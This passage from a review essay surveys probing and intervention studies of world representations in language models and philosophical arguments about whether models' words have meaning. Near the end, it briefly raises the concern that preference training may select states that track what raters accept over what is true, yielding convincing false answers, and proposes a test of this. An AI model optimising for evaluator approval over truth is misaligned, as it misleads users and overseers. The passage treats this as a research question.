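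According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), later studies have reported related findings for other language models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) found only weak agreement between colour representations in six newer models and human perception. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.2, where 1 means the same arrangement of colours. They peaked in early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. Agreement between languages was higher, at 0.15 to 0.7.

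Even so, probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy in the layers where agreement with perception peaked. A model can distinguish red from orange without representing them as being as similar as they look. Some of the low scores may also come from the descriptions, which included names such as "garden's darkest night", from which a person would not learn much about the colour either.

### Places and dates

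Researchers can get the facts about places and dates from databases. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict their latitude and longitude from the model's activations. On places left out of the training, the probe for the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 out of a possible 1. Probes for the same model reached 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

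The probe could score well even if the model only represented which country a place is in, because the probe could learn the countries' locations itself. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training. The average error on these countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents locations.

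*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tried the same task without a language model. Averages of fixed word vectors, similar to those from fastText, gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every method was poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles did as well as Llama-2-7B on years of death.

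Even a network that has learned nothing can give an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Beckmann and colleagues got that value when they read the coordinates of Manhattan intersections from a network with random weights, compared with 0.99 from their trained taxi network.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word statistics can carry information about places and dates. Two months appear together in text at a rate that depends on the time between them, so January and February appear together about as often as June and July. They proved that this regularity makes simple word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle, and their predictions also fit large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Other words that vary with the season could supply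 the same information.

The text has this pattern because of how the year works, so word statistics and the structure of the world are compatible explanations. But a successful probe can't show that a language model has done more than learn the pattern, or that the model uses it.

Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that Llama-2-7B uses its internal representation of time. They fixed one neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written, and this could change the predicted decade for all three. Barenholtz's word vectors don't explain this result, though three titles are a small sample.

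### Objects in a story

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied texts describing situations that change from step to step, as a chess position does, rather than fixed facts such as the location of Paris. Some came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures and keeps track of every object. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the program records that the chest is empty, even if the text never says so. The others, from a collection called Alchemy, were instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids, with a record of what each beaker contained after every step.

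The researchers trained two language models, BART and T5, to continue these texts, and then tried to read the current facts from their activations. The table gives the results for T5.

| | TextWorld (%) | Alchemy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with every fact right | 96.9 | 75.5 |
| Objects right if nothing had changed | 74.1 | 62.7 |
| Whole situations right | 53.8 | 14.3 |

As with chessboards, most objects can be read correctly even when few situations are read without error. Alchemy problems have seven beakers, and if each reading had an independent 75.5% chance of being right, all seven would be right about 14% of the time.

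Li, Nye and Andreas also edited T5's activations. They used two texts in which the beakers start with the same contents. Somebody drains the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the edit, 75% of T5's next instructions were consistent with both being empty. Without the edit, 38% were after the first text and 29% after the second.

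This is good evidence that T5 uses the contents it represents. Li, Nye and Andreas point out that it doesn't show whether a model's false statements come from errors in its internal state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested models on Alchemy through their predictions instead of a probe, and its results contradicted those of Li, Nye and Andreas. Information that a probe can read from a model may therefore not reliably appear in what the model writes.

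Later studies have extended the approach to richer descriptions. Feng and colleagues used propositional probes to decode whole facts from short stories, and Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, decoded where objects stand in described scenes. Both groups knew the facts because they had generated the stories and scenes.

Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a useful control by Charles Jin, who trained a model on programs that steer a simulated robot. A probe could read the robot's direction from the model's activations, but the probe might have been computing the direction itself from the program. To test this, Jin changed what the instructions meant. The probe did not adapt to the new meanings, though it should have been able to if it were doing its own calculation.

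### Linking words to a scene

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines how a model learns to connect speech with its surroundings. Wu and colleagues used transcripts of conversations with children that include notes on the scene, such as "takes book from mother". Normally, "book" would be the same token in the notes and in speech, so a model could just repeat it. The researchers instead gave each word two tokens, an environmental one for the notes and a linguistic one for speech. At the start of training, the model has no information that the two are related.

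In a typical test, the notes mention that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The linguistic token for "book" should now be more probable than if the notes had mentioned a toy. For a word $v$, Wu and colleagues measure this by

$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(v_{\text{LAN}} \mid c,\, v_{\text{ENV}})}{P(v_{\text{LAN}} \mid c,\, u_{\text{ENV}})}\right],$$

where $c$ is the rest of the text and $u$ is a different object. If the matching note raises the probability from 2% to 8%, $G$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. They averaged over 100 nouns, with ten contexts and 99 wrong objects for each. A positive $G$ counts as grounding.

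Grounding appeared in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer type of network, but not in LSTMs, an older type. Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTM result to the way these networks compress the past into a running summary and can't look up an earlier item by its content. Mamba-2 also compresses the past into a running summary, so compression alone can't explain the difference.

In a 12-layer transformer, the connection depends on attention heads called aggregate heads, which carry information from the environmental token to the position just before the predicted word, mostly around layers 7 and 8. After 20,000 training steps, switching them off raised the average surprisal (the negative log probability) of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, roughly halving its probability. Switching off the same number of random heads made no difference, nor did switching off "gather" heads, which collect information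 at the environmental token in layers 3 and 4.

Wu and colleagues chose the aggregate heads because they influenced this prediction, so some loss was likely. The experiment confirms that the information passes through these heads. But the heads may fetch any relevant earlier word, not only words for things in the scene.

They also argue that the models learned more than which tokens occur together. Early in training, words whose two tokens often appeared in the same passage had the highest $G$. Later, this frequency explained less of the difference in $G$ between words, while $G$ kept rising. But this may be because rare words caught up with common ones. The two tokens for "book" start out unrelated, so the model can only link them, directly or indirectly, through the passages in which they and other words appear.

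The notes are also text, so this experiment links one set of symbols to another. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated it with photographs, using a vision network trained only on images to turn them into activations. For the mismatched cases, they used an image generator to replace the object in the photograph. The effect was smaller, but removing the aggregate heads again did more damage than removing random ones. They saw similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that processes images and text, but did not test them systematically.

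The test also measures only whether the right noun becomes more likely. A model could pass it and still output the false statement that the book is on the table.

### Possible and impossible events

The rules of chess clearly separate legal moves from illegal ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Brown University, looked for a similar boundary in language models' representations of everyday events. The events were commonplace, improbable, impossible or nonsensical, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday", respectively. Experts' labels, rather than fixed rules, determined each event's category.

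For each pair of categories, the researchers took matching sentences and subtracted the activations at the full stop of one from those of the other. The average difference gives a direction:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^+ - r_i^-\right).$$

They classified a new pair of sentences by checking which sentence's activations pointed further along $\bar v$. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked at least as well on every pair of categories tested as comparing the sentences' probabilities, and sometimes much better. Smaller models did worse and gave mixed results.

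Probability is a poor guide to whether an event is possible because it also reflects which words usually go together. A model may assign a higher probability to "the scientific research was funded by the microscope" than to the same sentence with "traveler", although a microscope can't fund anything. The directions reliably classified such pairs.

They also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". The two sentences contain the same words, so Barenholtz's averaged word vectors would be identical for both. The models' activations must therefore contain more than the associations of the individual words.

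Models first learned to separate nonsense from the other categories, then commonplace events from impossible ones, then commonplace events from improbable ones. They learned to separate improbable from impossible events last, a distinction that young children also find difficult. The same order appeared during training, from layer to layer, and from smaller to larger models.

Lepori and colleagues then replaced the experts' labels with ordinary people's answers. They used the directions in Gemma-2-9B to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared that prediction with one based on the sentence's probability.

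| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" (%) | Predicted from directions (%) | Predicted from probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The directions track people's judgements well in these examples, but those judgements can be wrong. Someone has stayed awake for 11 days, so staying awake for five is possible, but almost half the participants denied this. A model that correctly judged it possible would score worse at predicting their answers.

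In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added the directions to two models' activations while the models generated text. "Someone measured the furniture using a" normally continued with "tape measure" or "ruler". With the direction for impossible events added, the continuations included "telescope" and "microscope", but also "laser", which can be used to measure furniture. The unmodified models assigned the text progressively lower probability as the added direction went from improbable to nonsensical. The researchers did not compare these directions with random ones of the same size, so some of this decrease may come from disrupting the models.

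### Conversations with changed wording

In *PRAGWORLD* (AAAI 2026), Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues tested whether models follow a conversation when a few words change. If one speaker asks whether oranges are in the garage and the other replies "I left the watermelons there", the reply suggests that the oranges are not there. Replacing "watermelons" with "oranges" reverses the answer. The seven kinds of change included negating a verb, swapping two objects, changing a number and replacing "and" with "or".

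Each question had a yes-or-no answer. In the hand-made part of the benchmark, one researcher wrote each answer and another checked it. Some answers depend on how people usually talk, rather than on fixed rules as they would in chess. For example, "Some grapefruits are in the playroom" normally suggests that not all of them are, but it could still be true if all of them were.

The table gives results for the hand-made part. A conversation counts as fully right only if the model answers correctly for the original and every altered version.

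| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Fully right (%) | "Yes" questions (%) | "No" questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 49.0 | 66.1 | 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5 | 72.1 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 94.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 70.9 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.1 | 53.2 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 98.7 |

The low scores in the fourth column mostly reflect errors that the models also make without any change in wording. The altered versions were barely harder than the originals, but there were about five versions of each conversation. A model with 71% accuracy and independent errors would get all five right only 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 43% of the time. Vashistha and colleagues instead conclude from the low scores that the models' representations of conversations are brittle.

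Many of these errors also seem to come from a bias towards answering "no". Llama-3.2-3B answered "no" almost every time, much as Qwen3-0.6B always answered "yes" to logic problems. Training on generated examples raised the share of conversations that Llama-3.2-3B got entirely right from 20% to 49%, perhaps partly by correcting this bias. In a separate test of what the speakers had said about people and objects, Llama-3.1-8B was right 85% of the time without extra training.

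The researchers also switched off part of one layer at a time in Phi-3.5-mini. Accuracy rose when they did this to any one of seven layers. They call these layers harmful and suspect that they rely on shortcuts. But in a model that favours one answer, switching off part of a layer could raise accuracy just by making the other answer more common. The researchers did not probe the model's internal state for the facts of the conversation, so a wrong answer could come from losing track of the oranges or from misreporting them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not apply to current ones.

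### Which chess methods carry over?

Probing and editing work well for everyday language, as they do for board games. Researchers can copy one beaker's activations into another text, much as they can erase a pawn from Chess-GPT's internal board, and in both cases they can predict how the output should change. Controls matter more for everyday language because words carry information about the world before any model processes them. A probe for the location of cities needs to be compared with word vectors as well as with an untrained network.

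Exhaustive checking is possible for everyday language only where a simulator or database exists. Balogh and Jelasity's attacks on chess networks need a list of all legal moves in every position. In Alchemy, a program can similarly rule out illegal actions, because it tracks which beakers are empty and an empty beaker can't be drained. Researchers could run the same kind of attack there or in TextWorld by searching for a story that makes a model get the key's location wrong.

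A FEN string records every piece on a chessboard, so if it shows no piece on d4, the square is empty. A database of facts about the world can be incomplete, and a street in Lyon may have a café even if the database lists none. Researchers can therefore use a database to confirm many true statements, but can refute a false one only if it contradicts something on record. For improbable events and hints in conversation, they have to ask people, so they can check only a sample of the statements a model might make.

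## Does an accurate internal model give a model's words meaning?

When researchers mark a model's sentence "the queen attacks the bishop" as false, they assume that it means what it would mean if a person had written it. Some philosophers and linguists reject this assumption. They think the sentence has meaning only for the people who read it, even if the model's internal representation of the board is perfect.

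### The argument from form

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rule book that told him how to answer strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside pass in questions, and the answers look like those of a native speaker, although Searle understands no Chinese. A computer also only applies rules to symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and room might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that a person could memorise the rules, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

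Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the idea in 2020 to programs that learn from patterns in text. In their version, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both speakers. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if an islander asked how to build a catapult for coconuts, because it had never come across a coconut.

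Chatbots now answer such questions plausibly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière therefore use a harder version of the thought experiment, in which the islanders may never notice the change. The quality of the messages then doesn't settle whether they mean anything.

The sceptics' case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns only from form, that is, from which words appear with which.
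2. Words have a meaning of their own only if something connects them to things outside language.
3. Nothing that a system learns from form alone can make this connection.
4. Using words meaningfully also takes an intention to communicate, which language models lack.
5. Therefore, a language model's words have meaning only for the people who read them.

Most chatbots no longer learn only from form, because companies also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images. Even plain text is more than form, because the world affects how people write. For example, people usually tell events in the order they happened.

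Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that words can have meaning without a connection to things. As Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise the argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, so its meaning must come from its relations to other concepts, and text provides rich evidence of those relations. But relations among words do not obviously determine what would make a sentence true. And if a word's meaning depends on all its relations, a change to one word could change the meaning of every other.

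### What would connect a word to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the sceptics that words need a connection to the world, but argue that some models trained only on text have one. They first distinguish five things researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to | Why it does not solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | It does, if a model has it |
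| Sensorimotor | Internal representations of how dogs look, sound or feel | These also need a connection to dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | It never leaves language |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog" | The speakers' words must already mean something |
| Epistemic | Entries about dogs in a database | The entries need a meaning too |

The second row is an argument against Harnad's own solution, which was to connect words to a learned ability to recognise things by sight. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on complete recordings of what people see, hear and do, which learns to predict how each recording continues. Its representation of "football" would be closely tied to images of a pitch and movements of kicking. But the network has only processed recordings, just as a language model has only processed text.

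In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the only one of the five that matters here, but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

### Information and selection

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in February 2026, sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a process of selection (evolution, learning or training) must have given it the function of carrying that information.

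The second condition makes error possible. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If it represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. If it evolved because it helped frogs catch flies, it represents flies, and a response to a bee is a mistake.

Models trained on text can carry information about the world because people who live in it wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their statements are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat language models as connected to the world through other people in the same way.

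The selection condition is harder to meet. A model learning to predict text succeeds if it predicts the right token, even if the sentence is false. But companies then train chatbots further on people's preferences, and raters look partly for accuracy. Internal states that help a model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the facts. On this account, carrying that information is their function, so a false answer is an error by the model's own standard as well as its readers'.

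The weak point is that raters reward answers that look true to them, so training may have selected internal states for tracking what raters will accept. What raters accept is usually true, but acceptance and truth differ when raters miss an error, much as flies and bees differ for the frog. If a state's function is to track approval, it performs that function even when the answer is false but convincing. A reward based on a chess engine, like the one used to train C1-4B, largely avoids this problem.

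Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough to give a model's words meaning. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, whose internal representation of the board helped it predict legal moves. Changing that representation changed the moves it predicted. They expect this to happen only in limited domains.

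A model can meet both conditions and still often be wrong. For example, an animal that flees from every rustle in the grass is usually mistaken, but its alarm is still about predators.

### What can experiments establish?

Probes and edits test only part of this account. Millière and Buckner explain that neither shows an internal state's function, which depends on how training produced the state.

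In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use a longer list of conditions: internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have beliefs and desires.

A system can meet such conditions without understanding. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges, but no cell understands what an edge is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore questions what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference would make a model's statements true or false in their own right. Searle could accept this and still deny that the model understands those statements.

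*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that attaching a language model to a camera or a robot does not by itself give its words reference, because training must also select internal states for tracking the world. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics now get this kind of training, which combines images, language and records of movements. They find it less clear which part represents anything in systems that combine a language model with tools and external memory. It could be the base model, a planning module or the whole system.

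They also consider that a model's internal states might represent the world in categories that people don't use. This would complicate probing, since researchers choose the labels. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" were a mild example, because people easily understood them once they thought to look for them.

One commenter on the post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes change nothing in principle. Another pointed out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a set temperature, until they work well. If tuning counts as selection, the controller's internal states represent temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, but representing something would then be a modest achievement.

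### Is borrowed meaning enough?

Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, is not persuaded that an accurate internal model gives a model's words meaning. He accepts that people learn most words through other words, and he and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But a speaker must learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they name. Blind people can learn about colours from what others tell them because they have directly grounded words to build on, which a model trained only on text lacks.

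This is also Harnad's answer to the uranium example, since a person who has never seen uranium has seen metal and felt heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their blog post that the models' complete dependence on people's contact with the world is a substantial difference, but they don't think it rules out reference.

Part of the disagreement is about the question itself. Harnad wants to know whether words mean something *to* the model, and says he does not know what "intrinsic meaning" is. He would be ready to believe that a robot means what it says if it acted independently and its abilities were indistinguishable from a person's over a lifetime.

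Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. People connect words to the world and write texts, and models exploit those texts without having their own access to the world.

To make this precise, they compare two routes from a person's situation $h$ to claims about the world. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable sources, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set that a person would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

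$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h),$$

and any claim in the first set but not the second is a hallucination. (This is a different property from the soundness of chess networks, which concerns legal moves.) If people in different situations send the same question, a model can be sure of a sound answer only if it keeps to claims that belong to the human set in all of them. Suppose that two players ask "Can I still castle?" without giving the position, and one has already moved the king. The model can safely state the rules for castling, but not answer yes or no.

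Under this definition, a hallucination is any unsupported claim, including a guess that happens to be true. An error copied from a trusted source may not count as one.

The framework is useful for classifying answers, but it can't settle whether a model's words have meaning of their own. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out how models work internally, so no result from a probe or an edit could affect their conclusion. They also define the step from the model's output to a claim about the world as the user's interpretation. In doing so, they assume that meaning comes from the reader, which Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute.

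### Words that refer through a community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a word still refers to something when its user borrows the reference from other speakers. According to Millière and Buckner, they build on the work of the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still talk about him, and can even say false things about him. The name refers to Feynman because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who first gave it to him. A model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the community that uses them.

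Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. This requirement brings back the premise that a model lacks the necessary intentions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends that premise by pointing out that the same words can express different things on different occasions. "The bishop took the knight" could be about chess or a kidnapping, and the paper argues that only the speaker's intention decides which.

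Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp argues that passing on a name requires no intention, because people can do it by repeating the name mechanically. A model's internal state might also help with the ambiguity. If its activations for "bishop" differ between chess and church, and editing them shows that the model uses the difference, then something in the model determines which meaning applies, though few philosophers would call that an intention.

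Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald regard language models as a cultural technology whose output inherits meaning from human text. New names are harder to explain this way. For example, a model can draw a picture out of text characters and give its parts names that no earlier speaker has used. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They suggest that such cases may justify attributing intentions to models, if doing so best explains the models' behaviour.

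### Matching structure

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that text, images, sound and brain activity share a common structure, and that this could explain how words get their meaning. For example, a network trained on text might represent "cat" as closer to "kitten" than to "truck", and a network trained on photographs might arrange pictures of them the same way, although neither network received the other's data.

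Some of the evidence they review is strong. One study matched a vision network to a language network without labelled pairs, then used the match to sort pictures into ten categories. It sorted 51% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Other evidence is weak. When researchers compared word representations with the brain activity of people listening to stories, the average correlation was 0.086 for a network that takes context into account and 0.057 for fastText, the simple word vectors from the colour study.

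Similar training methods might also produce similar structures, a concern Ramidi and Scharp discuss. In the Othello experiments with renamed squares, even randomised directions looked fairly similar once aligned.

Ramidi and Scharp explain the match by saying that people tend to mention together what they experience together. For example, hikers write about mountains, trails and camping in the same texts because they experience them on the same trips. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that words are grounded if they have the right patterns of co-occurrence and the world caused those patterns in the right way, through people's experience.

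They reject the stronger claim that networks are discovering the fundamental structure of reality. The word "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English as its equivalent has in Portuguese, and photographs can't explain this because dragons don't exist. The shared structure reflects how people experience the world and describe both real and imaginary things.

Ramidi and Scharp also argue that if the octopus had a camera, it could look for a mapping between the structure of its images and that of the islanders' words, and so work out what "coconut" refers to without having seen one. But Bender and Koller's octopus has no camera. The argument shows how much text could contribute once a system has some other contact with the world, and leaves open whether text alone is enough.

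### Two test cases

A network like Othello-GPT represents the board accurately and uses that representation, but it produces only moves. A chatbot may write fluently about bishops while losing track of where they are on the board. The table shows what each view implies about these two cases.

| What gives words meaning | Accurate board, no sentences | Fluent sentences, poor board |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding or intention (Searle, Bender and Koller) | No meaning | No meaning |
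| Direct contact with things (Harnad) | No meaning to the network | No meaning to the chatbot |
| Information and selection | Internal state is about the board | "Bishop" can refer, and the sentence is false |
| Human readers (circumvention) | Moves have meaning once a person reads them as moves | Borrowed meaning, and the sentence is a hallucination |
| Use in a community | Moves may refer if the network counts as a member | "Bishop" refers if the chatbot counts as a member |
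| Matching structure with the right cause | Structure fits, cause is doubtful | "Bishop" keeps its place among other words |

Under each of these views, the chatbot's word "bishop" does not get its meaning from an accurate picture of the current position. If the chatbot loses track of the board and says "the queen attacks the bishop" when it doesn't, the sentence is false, and a sentence has to mean something to be false. An accurate internal board matters most on the information-and-selection view, where it is evidence that the network represents something beyond the text.

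The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games poses a problem for views that rely on human experience. A program generated those games, so they reflect no player's experience, yet the network still learned to track a board. Floridi and colleagues could reply that "C5" names a square only because people read it that way. This is plausible for the move itself, but it doesn't explain why editing the internal board changes the network's moves to match when nobody is reading them.

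It also matters where the chatbot's error arose. Millière and Buckner describe a test for this, using the example of a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the model's activations, and changing the activations to encode "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject.

The same test could show whether a chatbot that overlooks the pawn on d4 no longer represents it internally, or still represents it but fails to mention it. The chatbot's words can refer in both cases.

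### Bishops and dogs

The rules of chess fully define what a bishop is. If a bishop goes missing, players can use a coin, and the coin is a bishop as long as they move it like one. But a robot that barks and fetches sticks is not a dog, however well it fits what people write about dogs. A sceptic can therefore accept that a network has learned from move records what bishops are, and still deny that this shows anything about the word "dog".

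Coelho Mollo and Millière largely agree that games are special. A game has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, while ordinary text is messy and follows few strict rules. A complete record of moves, together with the rules, also determines the whole position, whereas no amount of text about dogs determines whether a particular dog is asleep now. A sceptic can therefore say that the board is only more form.

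Even in Othello, structure alone does not determine what everything refers to. If the board is rotated by half a turn, C5 lands on F4 and every legal game remains legal, so the pattern of relations among squares can't determine whether a state in the network represents C5 or F4. The state is tied to C5 because it responds to discs on C5 in the games the network processes. Reference needs a causal connection even in a game, and for the word "dog" that connection runs through people who have encountered dogs.

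Othello-GPT counts against the claim that learning from form can never produce an internal state that tracks anything other than form, provided the board itself counts as something other than form. It does not show that language models have a state that tracks dogs. The arguments that a model's word "dog" refers to dogs rest on preference training or on the community that uses the word, not on evidence from models trained on board games.

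Words vary in how much their meaning depends on rules and conventions. "Checkmate" and "Tuesday" depend on them almost entirely, "mayor" partly, and "dog" hardly at all. A model's success in games is therefore better evidence about words like "checkmate" and "Tuesday" than about words like "dog".

Researchers could test the argument from preference training in a simulated world such as TextWorld, where a program records every fact. They could reward one copy of a model for true statements and another for statements that convince a judge who cannot see the simulation. If training works as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, the first copy should keep and use internal states that track the facts even when the judge would be fooled. If the second copy's states followed the judge's opinion in those cases, ordinary preference training might also select for what people believe about dogs instead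 of what is true of them.
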